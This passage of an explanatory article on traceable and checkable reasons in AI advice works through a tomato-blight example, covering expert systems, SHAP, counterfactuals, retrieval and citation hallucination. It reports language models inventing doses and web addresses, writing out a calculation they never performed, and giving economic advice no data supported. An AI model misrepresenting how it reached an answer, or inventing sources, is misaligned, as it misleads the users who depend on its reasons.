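# Traceable and checkable reasons in AI advice

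## What it means for advice to have traceable and checkable reasons

An advisory system is a computer system that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. Farmers use such systems to time their spraying, doctors to choose between treatments, and banks to assess loan applications. A bare recommendation ("spray today", "decline the loan") gives the person little basis for judging it, so designers usually attach reasons, such as a cited document, a rule or a written argument. Advice is *traceable* when someone can follow its path from inputs and sources to output in a record. It is *checkable* when someone can test whether it is correct with much less effort than working it out afresh. Some papers use "verifiable" to mean checkable.

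Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a system that answers yes or no to whether a maze has a way through. If it only says "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check the answer by following it, which takes much less work than solving the maze because the effort grows only with the length of the path. If the drawn path runs through a wall, that path fails, but the answer may still be right because another path may exist. If the maze has three exits and the person wants the nearest, one path settles very little, and Fok and Weld expect that she would need the shortest path to each exit. Checkability is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the question as much as on the reason.

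### From the label to the field

This example and its figures are invented. After a wet week, a tomato grower finds brown patches on some leaves. She asks an advisory system whether to spray against late blight (a fast-spreading disease of tomatoes and potatoes), at what dose, and how long to wait before harvest. The current label on her fungicide lists a dose of 2 g per litre of water and a wait of 7 days between spraying and picking. The system tells her to spray today at 2 g per litre and wait 7 days.

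Many advisory systems now write their answers with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. If a user asks for a dose, the model produces a likely-looking one, which may be right. But prediction alone doesn't involve looking anything up, so the model can produce a figure or a reference that no document contains. Researchers call this hallucination. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) already treated it as a well-known fault of the models of that time. The steps behind an answer matter because a fabricated dose looks the same as a real one.

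The first of those steps is the collection of documents that the system's operators have loaded. They may have loaded last year's label, or one from a country where the same brand name is used for a different mixture. *Provenance*, the recorded origin of a piece of information (document, version, page, publisher), helps protect against such mistakes. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, from which a reader can judge its quality and reliability. A file name is poor provenance, since anyone can replace the file and keep the name. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026), a study of release records for AI software, describes one organisation whose release list had every file's digital fingerprint right but the name of the release wrong twelve times in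 a row.

The system then has to find the right passage in the document. A label may list doses in a table with one row per crop, so a search can find the right label but return the dose for potatoes when the question is about another crop.

The system draws a claim from the passage. A source gives *support* to a claim when the source, read on its own, establishes the claim. Rashkin and colleagues test this by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s is the claim. The claim has to be complete before anyone can apply the test. In their example, nobody can check the answer "he was 25 years old" against a source until it is expanded to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Similarly, "Wait 7 days" is incomplete until someone adds the product, the crop,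 and the two events between which the days run. The test also specifies a point in time, which matters for labels because manufacturers revise them. Some claims need a step of reasoning. A grower with a 15-litre sprayer wants the answer "30 g", a number that appears nowhere on the label, but the label and the tank size together support it.

A less visible fault is that the documents listed under an answer may not be the ones that shaped it. *ProvenAI* (2026) therefore distinguishes the documents an answer nominally used from those the output was actually sensitive to.

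Everything so far concerns tomatoes in general, but the grower needs advice about her own field. The brown patches may be some other disease. She may also be planning to pick in five days, in which case the 7-day wait rules out spraying before harvest, whatever the disease is. Her picking date isn't on the label, so a system that doesn't get it from her can cite the label accurately and still give useless advice.

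A recommendation can be bad even if all the facts behind it are true, because the system may have left out something important. For example, it might recommend spraying without considering a forecast of heavy rain within the hour, which would wash the spray off.

The last step is the grower's own decision. She may measure out the wrong amount or reject good advice. If she accepts wrong advice, that is *overreliance*. The hope in leaving the decision to a person is *complementary performance*, in which person and system together do better than either alone. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person sorting images into a thousand classes is right 80% of the time and the system only 10%, but the person can always tell when the system is right. She accepts its answer in those cases and works alone in the rest, so the pair is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases. Even a very poor adviser improves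 the result here, but only because she can tell when it is right, which is why Fok and Weld hold that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow checking.

### Where the properties come apart

"Reason" can mean either what counts in favour of an action or what motivates someone to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax may still be a good one, and her motive is not evidence for or against it.

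The same distinction applies to machines. An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced its output, while a *justification* gives the reasons why the recommendation is right. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, report the distinction as two questions, how the system arrived at its prediction and why anyone should believe it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, considers justification the better standard for consumers whose credit a bank has scored. But a justification may persuade a user to adopt a system without telling her where it fails. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a system that comes with the assurance that the best physicians in the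 country contributed to it.

An explanation or citation is *faithful* when it reports what actually influenced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

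Suppose first that the system's collection holds only a superseded label, which gave 3 g per litre and 3 days. The system repeats those figures and cites the page. The answer is traceable and the passage supports it, but a grower who follows it will use 50% more than she should and pick four days early. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude this problem from their test. They take the source as given and leave its quality to separate measures. Azarang makes a related point about software records, distinguishing provenance (where a thing came from), traceability (how things relate) and "justifiability" (whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step). Only a check of justifiability can find that a step was unwarranted. The trace is still useful because it includes the label's date, so anyone who knows of the newer edition can quickly find the mistake.

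In the reverse case, a language model correctly gives 2 g and 7 days but cites no source. The advice is untraceable, but the grower can still check it by reading the packet in her shed. If she had asked whether two products may be mixed in one tank, and the answer was somewhere in forty leaflets, she would have spent an afternoon looking for it without a reference. Traceability and checkability are different properties, but in practice a good trace often makes advice quicker to check.

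A disease model might add up four hundred weighted weather and crop measurements. Its operators can print every weight, and the printout is about as faithful as an explanation gets, since the weights are the calculation, but the grower can't use it. Fok and Weld give the weights of a large linear model as an example of a faithful explanation that nobody can feasibly use to verify an answer. Repeating the whole sum on a computer would show only that the model had added correctly, not whether blight threatens the grower's field.

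An answer can also be checkable when the system's explanation of how it reached that answer is false. Suppose the system arrives at "30 g" because that figure is common in its training text, then writes out 2 × 15 = 30 as if it had calculated. This misdescribes how it got the answer, but the multiplication is correct and anyone can redo it. Similarly, if someone guesses a theorem and only later finds a proof, others can check the proof even though it doesn't describe how the person arrived at the theorem.

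Philosophers have argued over a similar case since 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* retells it with a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that does establish innocence, but he keeps believing only because of his faith in the cards. Keith Lehrer, who devised the example, thought the reasoning could give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the belief rests solely on the cards, it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows. Much of this dispute can be set aside for advice, because it concerns the lawyer's state of mind, and a court can examine the argument without settling it. The grower is in the same position as the court. Fok and Weld reach the same conclusion for a single isolated decision, where they rank verifiability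 above faithfulness, but they grant that faithful explanations may help a person learn over time what a system can do. That concession seems important, because anyone judging whether the lawyer will be right about his next client, for whom there may be no proof, needs to know that he relies on the cards.

### Who needs reasons, and for what

The right kind of reason depends on who is asking. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations on explaining AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect. Its *What goes into an explanation?* names three audiences (staff who use the system, people affected, and auditors or outside reviewers) and says that each may need a different level of detail.

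The grower has a few minutes before she acts. She needs the dose, the page it came from, and the conditions under which the advice no longer holds, such as an early harvest. An agronomist reviewing the advice has more time and knowledge, and will want the weather data, the reasons for the diagnosis, and the alternatives the system did not choose.

An auditor arrives months later, when the operators may have replaced both the label and the software. The auditor can still reconstruct a past recommendation from an *audit log*, a stored record of inputs, versions, sources, steps and outputs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also ties traceability to time, defining it as the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given moment.

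Someone harmed by advice may never have seen it, such as a wholesaler whose tomatoes fail a residue test after the grower followed the old label. He needs to find out what went wrong and who is responsible. The ICO's guidance covers similar needs: the reasons for a decision help someone argue against it, and an account of responsibility gives them a person or team to contact for a human review. A reason is not always the right remedy. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems (2023)* considers an AI system that tests for covid from the sound of a voice, and suggests that someone who doubts the result may be better served by an ordinary test than by a list of the voice features the system used.

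### Facts, forecasts and values

The grower's questions about dose and waiting time have known right answers, but her first question, whether to spray at all, is of a different kind. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from the psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his co-authors between "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer within an agreed system of words or mathematics, and "judgmental" tasks, which require evaluation. For an answer to be demonstrable, the people involved must also share the system, have enough information, and know enough to recognise a correct solution. Whoever has the solution needs the ability, the will and the time to show it. Even the dose on the label does not meet these conditions for a grower who cannot read the label's language.

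To see how far a check on the first question can go, suppose that spraying costs €60 per hectare, that blight would destroy €1,000 worth of fruit, and that the spray would save 80% of that, or €800. Spraying then pays on average if the chance of blight is above 60/800, or 7.5%. The system estimates the chance at 20% and recommends spraying. The grower can compare the €60 with her invoice and redo the division, and an agronomist can compare the 80% with field trials. Nobody can check the 20% in the same way. If the grower doesn't spray and no blight comes, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because it gave an 80% chance of no blight. Only a long series of forecasts would test it, since blight should follow about one in five of the system's 20% forecasts.

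Fok and Weld illustrate the point with two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The system gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. It would be odd to call the bank's reliance on the advice appropriate in one case but not the other. *Reasons for Action* discusses Judith Thomson's more extreme example, in which flipping a light switch at home will, by an unforeseeable coincidence, burn the neighbour. One ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but one may given what one knows. Advice that depends on a forecast should be assessed by what the system and the grower knew on the day, which requires a record of what they knew.

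Value judgements are even harder to check. The 7.5% threshold is for a grower who cares about her average return. If losing this crop would mean losing the farm, she might reasonably spray at 3%. She might also reasonably hold off at 20%, partly because her customers pay extra for unsprayed fruit and partly because she dislikes spraying, which may not be a matter of price. She can make either choice without being wrong about blight or the label, so there is no error for a check to find. The most the system can do is state the value judgement it has assumed, so that she can replace it with her own.

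## Reasons drawn from rules and prediction models

The oldest way for an advisory system to give reasons is to show the rules it applied. Systems of this type, called expert systems, store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One of the first was MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. A doctor could type WHY or HOW during a consultation, and *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program worked out its reply.

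### Replaying the rules

A version for the tomato grower needs only two rules. Under Rule 1, if the leaves have brown patches and the past week was wet, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) of late blight. Under Rule 2, if the disease is late blight and harvest is at least 7 days away, the system recommends spraying at 2 g per litre. Like MYCIN, the system works backwards from its goal. To decide about spraying, it first tries Rule 2, which depends on the disease. It then tries Rule 1, which depends on the leaves and the weather. It asks the grower for any fact that no rule can supply.

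Suppose she has reported the patches, the system asks whether the week was wet, and she types WHY. The system replies that it is trying to identify the disease and that, given the brown patches she has reported, a wet week would be strong evidence of late blight. If she types WHY again, it moves up a level and shows Rule 2 and the decision about spraying. HOW works in the other direction. If she asks how the system concluded that the disease is late blight, it names Rule 1. If she asks how it knows about the patches, it answers "You said so", as MYCIN did in such cases.

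MYCIN generated these replies from its rules. Its programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, including rules that experts added later. During a consultation it also built a "history tree", a record of each goal, the rules it tried, and the reason any rule failed, so it could explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion. If the grower plans to pick in five days, Rule 2 fails on its second condition, and the system can show her which condition failed.

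An explanation of this kind is almost guaranteed to be faithful, because its text comes from the same rules that produced the advice. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, contrasts it with "canned" text, which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of the program. If someone later changes the code but not the text, the text will describe steps the program no longer takes.

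### Why a rule is sound

Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that helped doctors set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked how it had calculated a target that looked low, which the program could explain from its own code. Another asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer that himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

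The program could print that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 when blood calcium was above 10, but it could not explain that high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The programmers had used that knowledge to write the rule but left it out of the program, which did not need it to run. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

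The tomato rules have the same gap. Rule 1 treats a wet week as evidence of blight because the organism that causes it infects wet leaves. A grower who sees only the rule, and not this reason, can't tell that a wet week outdoors is weak evidence if her tomatoes are under glass and their leaves stayed dry. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's links between findings and diseases are also condensed from underlying models of disease, and that only those models can support them.

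Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisor and recorded how it did so. He gave it a "domain model" of causes and effects (low potassium, for example, makes the heart more likely to beat from the wrong place, which can lead to a fatal rhythm) and "domain principles", such as reducing the dose if something about the patient makes a drug's harmful effect worse. The program searched the model for everything that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote code to check for each. When a doctor asked why the advisor needed a potassium reading, XPLAIN used its record of that step to explain in English that low potassium and digitalis both raise the risk of the same fatal rhythm, so the advisor lowers the dose when potassium is low.

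A doctor can dispute a causal claim like this more easily than a bare multiplier of 0.75. For example, the old advisor counted advanced age among the factors that make a patient sensitive to digitalis, but Swartout had come to think that age acts mainly by slowing the kidneys, so that the drug stays in the body longer. XPLAIN's justifications still stop at the domain model. It could report that low potassium has this effect on the heart, but its only evidence was that someone had entered the claim. Someone also has to write a new domain model for each subject.

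*Strategy* explanations describe how a system approaches a problem. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) traces them to NEOMYCIN, a teaching system descended from MYCIN, which stored its problem-solving strategy separately from its medical facts. For the tomatoes, a trace would list Rules 1 and 2, a justification would explain why wet leaves matter, and a strategy explanation might be that the system checks for fast-spreading diseases first because delay does the most harm with those.

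*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared trace, justification and strategy explanations. In a laboratory experiment, twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system, with all three types of explanation available. The explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Swartout's view of what users want, but the sample was small and the experiment measured acceptance, not whether explanations lead to better decisions. Later user experiments took up that question. Ye and Johnson expected their result to carry over to other fields where decisions have serious consequences and nobody can readily verify them. In those fields a convincing justification of a wrong conclusion could do a lot of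 harm, because users have little else to judge it by.

### Dividing up a prediction

Every rule in an expert system was written by a person who had some reason for it. Many current advisory systems instead use prediction models. During training, a computer adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit past data, and nobody has to know why a particular number works. A system like XPLAIN would have no programmer's knowledge to recover from such a model. Researchers have mostly settled for the narrower question of how much each input contributed to a given prediction.

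One popular answer comes from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each adds, and SHAP, a widely used family of methods, treats a model's inputs ("features") as the team. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i becomes known as well. The first bracket is a weight. It makes the result equal to the average change over all the orders in which the features could become known.

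Take an invented model of grain yield in tonnes per hectare:

yield = 2 + 0.02 × nitrogen + 0.5 × irrigated

Nitrogen is measured in kilograms per hectare, and "irrigated" is 1 or 0. In the training data, fields got 80 kg on average and 40% had irrigation, so the average prediction is 2 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 3.8. One farmer's field got 100 kg and has irrigation, so the model predicts 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. Shapley values divide the extra 0.7 between nitrogen and irrigation.

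| What is known about the field | Average prediction (t/ha) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 |
| Nitrogen only | 4.2 |
| Irrigation only | 4.1 |
| Both | 4.5 |

Nitrogen raises the prediction from 3.8 to 4.2 if it becomes known first, and from 4.1 to 4.5 if it becomes known second, so its share is 0.4 in both cases. Irrigation adds 0.3 in either order. The shares sum to 0.7, the difference between this field's prediction of 4.5 and the average of 3.8, because Shapley values always sum to that difference. The farmer can read the result as "your field is predicted to do better than average, mostly because of nitrogen".

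The calculation does not establish that more nitrogen would raise the yield. It describes the formula, which in turn describes a pattern in past records. The farmers who bought more fertiliser may also have had better soil, or more money for weeding. If so, the model's estimate of nitrogen's effect would include the effects of soil or weeding. Even if nitrogen did help in the past, adding more eventually stops raising yields, and a heavily fertilised cereal crop may fall over. Finding out what an extra 20 kg would do requires a field trial, or at least a crop simulation that represents how plants use nitrogen.

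The shares also depend on which district the field is compared with. If the model's operators compared this field with a district that averages 110 kg, nitrogen's share would be 0.02 × (100 − 110) = −0.2. Nitrogen would then appear as a drawback, although neither the model nor the field has changed.

### When the methods disagree

SHAP has several alternatives. LIME fits a small linear model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. Integrated Gradients adds up how steeply the output changes along a path from a reference input to the real one. Krishna and colleagues compared six such methods on four datasets, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are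 unrelated.

*GRANITE* (2026) cites two main causes, the first of which is interaction between features. Suppose a model adds 1 tonne only when a field has both fertiliser and irrigation. Removing either one loses the whole tonne, so a method that measures the loss from removing one feature assigns 1 tonne to each. Shapley values assign half a tonne to each, and both results describe the model correctly.

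The other cause is correlation. Suppose that in the yield data every irrigated field got exactly 100 kg of nitrogen and no dry field did. Someone who learns that a field got 100 kg then also knows that it is irrigated, so the average prediction with "nitrogen only" rises from 4.2 to 4.5. The average with "irrigation only" also rises to 4.5, and the shares become 0.35 each, instead of 0.4 and 0.3. Some versions of SHAP account for correlations, but according to *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025), common implementations assume that features are independent, which can make their results misleading when they are not. Correlations are common in farm data, since rain, temperature and sunshine vary together.

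*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most reported disagreements are unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. A disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same settings, including the reference point and the treatment of missing features. A single method is more worrying if it ranks the features differently from one run to the next under fixed settings. The argument seems right, but it helps a specialist more than a farmer, who usually sees one chart with no mention of its settings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) summarises Krishna and colleagues as finding that even practitioners cannot reliably resolve these disagreements.

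That paper also examines the disagreement that comes from changing the model while keeping the method (SHAP) fixed. Models that make the same predictions can receive different attributions. A company could therefore replace its model with one that gives every farmer the same advice but different reasons for it.

Agreement among several methods is somewhat reassuring. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME, finds agreement across methods the most informative result and suggests that conflicts may arise where data are sparse or features interact. But methods can agree about a model that is wrong, and agreement does not replace testing the attributions. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes two such tests. Hooker and colleagues deleted the inputs that a method ranked as important and retrained the model to see how much accuracy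 it lost. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods that highlight the important part of a chest X-ray, and all seven did significantly worse than radiologists.

### What would have changed the advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced different advice. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because it can inform people about a decision without disclosing the model. The usual method searches for the smallest change that alters the output. For example, a system that recommends phosphorus fertiliser might add that it would have advised applying none if the soil test had been above 25 mg per kg.

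The farmer can easily check this by entering 26 and seeing whether the advice changes. The explanation also shows her which measurement matters. If her test came back at 24, a small laboratory error could reverse the recommendation, and a second test may be worth the money. If the result was 8, she doesn't need a second test. A list of main factors, such as lenders give to applicants they turn down, doesn't show how close the case was.

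However, a decision usually has more than one counterfactual. Suppose a system uses the yield formula above and advises a farmer to sign a supply contract only if the predicted yield is at least 4.1 tonnes. Her field got 80 kg of nitrogen and has no irrigation, so the prediction is 3.6. Irrigation would bring it to 4.1, and so would another 25 kg of nitrogen. The "smallest" change depends on how the designers weigh fertiliser against irrigation, and the farmer may never learn that they made that choice. The smallest change may also be useless to her if it involves something she cannot alter, such as how sandy her soil is.

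Counterfactuals share the causal weakness of Shapley values. Another 25 kg would certainly change the prediction, but it might not change the harvest, and a farmer who signed the contract on that basis could fall short. Counterfactuals can also become outdated. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* notes that methods of this kind assume a fixed model, so if the company retrains the model while a farmer spends a year meeting the stated condition, that condition may no longer apply. A counterfactual also doesn't justify the threshold. The soil test example shows that the system switches at 25 mg, but not whether 25 mg is the right threshold.

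### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation produced separately from a model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. She recommends building a model that people can read instead.

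Rudin argues that for data in tables with meaningful columns, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years from age, sex and number of past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used and whose formula is secret. She argues that such results are plausible because when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

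Rudin's case is weaker for photographs, sound and text, where a single data point, such as a pixel, means nothing by itself. This includes systems that diagnose blight from a picture of a leaf. She also acknowledges that a good simple model can take more skill and computing time to build than a complex one. The philosopher Alex John London objects on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long prescribed drugs that work in trials even though nobody understands why they work, and he argues that careful testing can justify relying on a model in the same way.

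London's point holds only if someone has tested the system on cases like those it will be used for. A readable model helps people notice when this condition isn't met. A farmer who can see that the model uses only nitrogen and irrigation knows at once that it doesn't account for last week's hailstorm.

However, being able to read a model does not show that it is right. The yield formula is about as readable as a model can be, but it leaves open whether nitrogen raises yields. Rudin's observation about equally good models also implies that if ten models fit the data using different features, readers can see how a simple one makes its predictions, but it is only one of ten possible accounts of the crop. Still, where a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, it is hard to see what the farmer gains from the opaque one.

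### Turning attributions into advice

Farmers rarely want a chart of Shapley values, but a language model can turn one into instructions. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model keeps revising its own text. They used 66 yearly records from 28 fields on one rice farm in Fukushima, Japan, covering 2021 to 2023. They trained a model to predict yield from soil, weather and management, and used SHAP to find the most influential features. They then gave the SHAP chart to the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it for recommendations to farmers.

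That first answer was Round 0. In each of ten further rounds, the language model chose extra analyses, wrote code for them and used the results to rewrite its advice. Twelve crop scientists with doctorates scored all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including clarity, practicality and scientific credibility. They saw the versions in random order and did not know which round each came from. Fourteen language models scored the versions in the same way.

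| Average score (1 to 7) | Round 0 | Best round | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop scientists | 3.68 | 4.91 (Round 3) | 2.64 |
| Language models | 4.78 | 6.21 (Round 4) | 5.18 |

Revision helped at first. In Round 0, the model advised farmers to keep "shallow flooding during hot periods", without giving a depth. In Round 3, it specified 3 to 5 cm of water in cool periods, and protective measures if the daily maximum stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. After that the advice became longer and more abstract, and by Round 10 the crop scientists rated it below the version the model started with. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that such a system should stop revising early. However, they followed only one series of texts from one language model, and the best stopping point may well differ in other cases.

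The language models scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists did, but they ranked the rounds in a broadly similar order, so as a group they could indicate roughly when to stop. The best individual model came within one round of the scientists' peak on seven of eight measures (the seven criteria and their average). The worst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one.

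The scores measure how good the advice looked to experts. No farmer rated it, and nobody tried it in a field. Even the best-rated version told farmers to "ensure" that daily maximum temperatures stay above 25 °C for the first 40 days after transplanting. Farmers can't control the temperature, though they can choose when to plant. The language model had turned a pattern in the data into an instruction, which is an easy mistake to make with an attribution chart. The evidence for the exact figure is also weak, because all the fields were on one farm and the records cover only three seasons of weather.

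The crop scientists' scores for how well the advice considered costs followed a different pattern from their other scores. They rose over the rounds, reaching 4.67 in Rounds 7 and 8, and were still 4.50 in Round 10. Yet the data contained no prices or costs, so the language model had no data to support its economic advice. Yamaguchi and colleagues published the code, charts and advice from every round, and readers can see from their summary that calculations of return on investment first appeared in Round 4.

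## Linking advice to its sources

In the rice experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, the language model gave economic advice without any data on prices or costs. One way to prevent this is to have the model answer from documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, and a language model writes its answer from those passages. RAG and web search are now standard among the major language model providers, as Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

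### From question to answer

The operators first choose the documents. For the tomato grower, they need the current labels of the fungicides sold in her country and a reliable guide to tomato diseases. *KrishokBondhu* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone service for Bengali farmers that draws on farming handbooks, extension manuals and NGO publications. Many such documents exist only as scanned pages, so software has to turn the images into text. If it misses the decimal point in "2.0 g", the grower will get a dose ten times too high even if every later step works perfectly.

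A program then splits each document into passages, since a whole manual is too long to match against one question. A bad split can separate a number from its heading. If the headings "dose per litre" and "days to harvest" end up in one passage and the row "tomato, 2 g, 7" in the next, a reader of the second passage can't tell that the 7 means days to harvest. When Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) built *KrishokChat*, a large set of test questions on farming in Bangladesh, they extracted tables separately because their method of splitting text destroyed the rows and columns.

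Next, the program builds an index, which can work by words or by meaning. An index of words records which passages contain each word. A formula such as BM25 then ranks passages by how many of the question's words they contain, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the length of the passage. An index of meanings stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each passage. A model produces the vectors, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program turns the question into a vector q, and scores each passage vector p by the cosine of the angle between them:

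similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Search of this second kind is known as *dense retrieval*.

Suppose the grower writes, "My tomatoes have brown patches after all this rain. Should I spray?" The passage she needs from the label reads "Late blight, tomato: 2 g per litre, 7 days before harvest". The only important word it shares with her question is "tomato", which appears in hundreds of other passages. Dense retrieval should do better by linking brown patches and rain to a description of blight in the disease guide. The program may then need a second search, for "late blight" and "tomato", to find the label.

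Some systems run both kinds of search and merge the results. One common method gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A passage that comes fifth in both lists gets 2/65, or 0.031, and one that comes first in one list and hundredth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/160, or 0.023. The method favours passages that rank fairly high in both lists.

Finally, the program gives the language model the best few passages and tells it to answer only from them, and the model writes "Spray at 2 g per litre and wait 7 days" with a citation to the label. The model may not follow the instruction. In *KrishokChat*, six models were given the correct passage and asked about crop treatments, and 4% to 7% of their answers still contained invented chemical information. The passage cut the rate for Gemini 2.5 from 15.9% to 4.9%, but raised it for two small models from about 2%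 to about 5%, probably because they attempted answers they would otherwise have avoided. Most of the six models were small or cheap to run, so stronger ones may do better.

### Who writes the citation

A language model can write a citation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by producing likely text. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch collected the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents (programs that search repeatedly and write long reports). Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though some may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved. Other failed addresses did have an archived copy, so their pages had existed but had since gone offline. For four of OpenAI's models, every failed address appeared to be invented.

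The two research agents cited far more pages than the other models and invented a larger share of them (10.7% against 4.8%), though Google's agent accounted for nearly all of that difference. A long list of references is therefore poor evidence of careful research. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier. Rao and colleagues gave three models, two of them newer than those ten, a tool for checking web addresses, and the share of broken addresses fell by a factor of 6 to 79.

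Alternatively, the model can choose a source and an ordinary program can copy the details from a stored record. Szeider (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague references to 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked it to produce the full entry for each. He repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results.

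| Result | Web search, model writes entry | Database search, model writes entry | Database search, program copies entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

The remaining entries had shortened author lists or were never found. With web search alone, the model sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. Database access alone was enough to stop this. Having a program copy the entries made them more complete, because the model had often left out page numbers and other details when it wrote them itself. But the model picked the wrong paper about 15% of the time under either arrangement, and a perfectly copied entry for the wrong paper gives the reader no hint of the mistake.

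The same method works for passages within a document. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of its Claude models that splits each document into sentences. The model outputs a pointer to the sentences it is citing, and a program extracts the quoted text and the page number. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. The programmer Simon Willison connects the feature to an earlier technique that Matt Yeung called "deterministic quoting", in which a program copies the quotations so that the model can't alter them. The feature can't cite a scanned label unless someone first converts the scan to text.

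A valid pointer shows that the passage exists, but testing whether it supports the claim requires separate methods. The model could write "wait 3 days" beside an exact quotation of the 7-day rule, and the grower would probably notice. She would be less likely to notice if the model took both the dose and the quotation from the row for potatoes, since the two would agree. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a similar point about research tools, arguing that RAG replaces invented sources with retrieval errors, which can be harder to spot because the cited source is real.

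### What search finds for farmers

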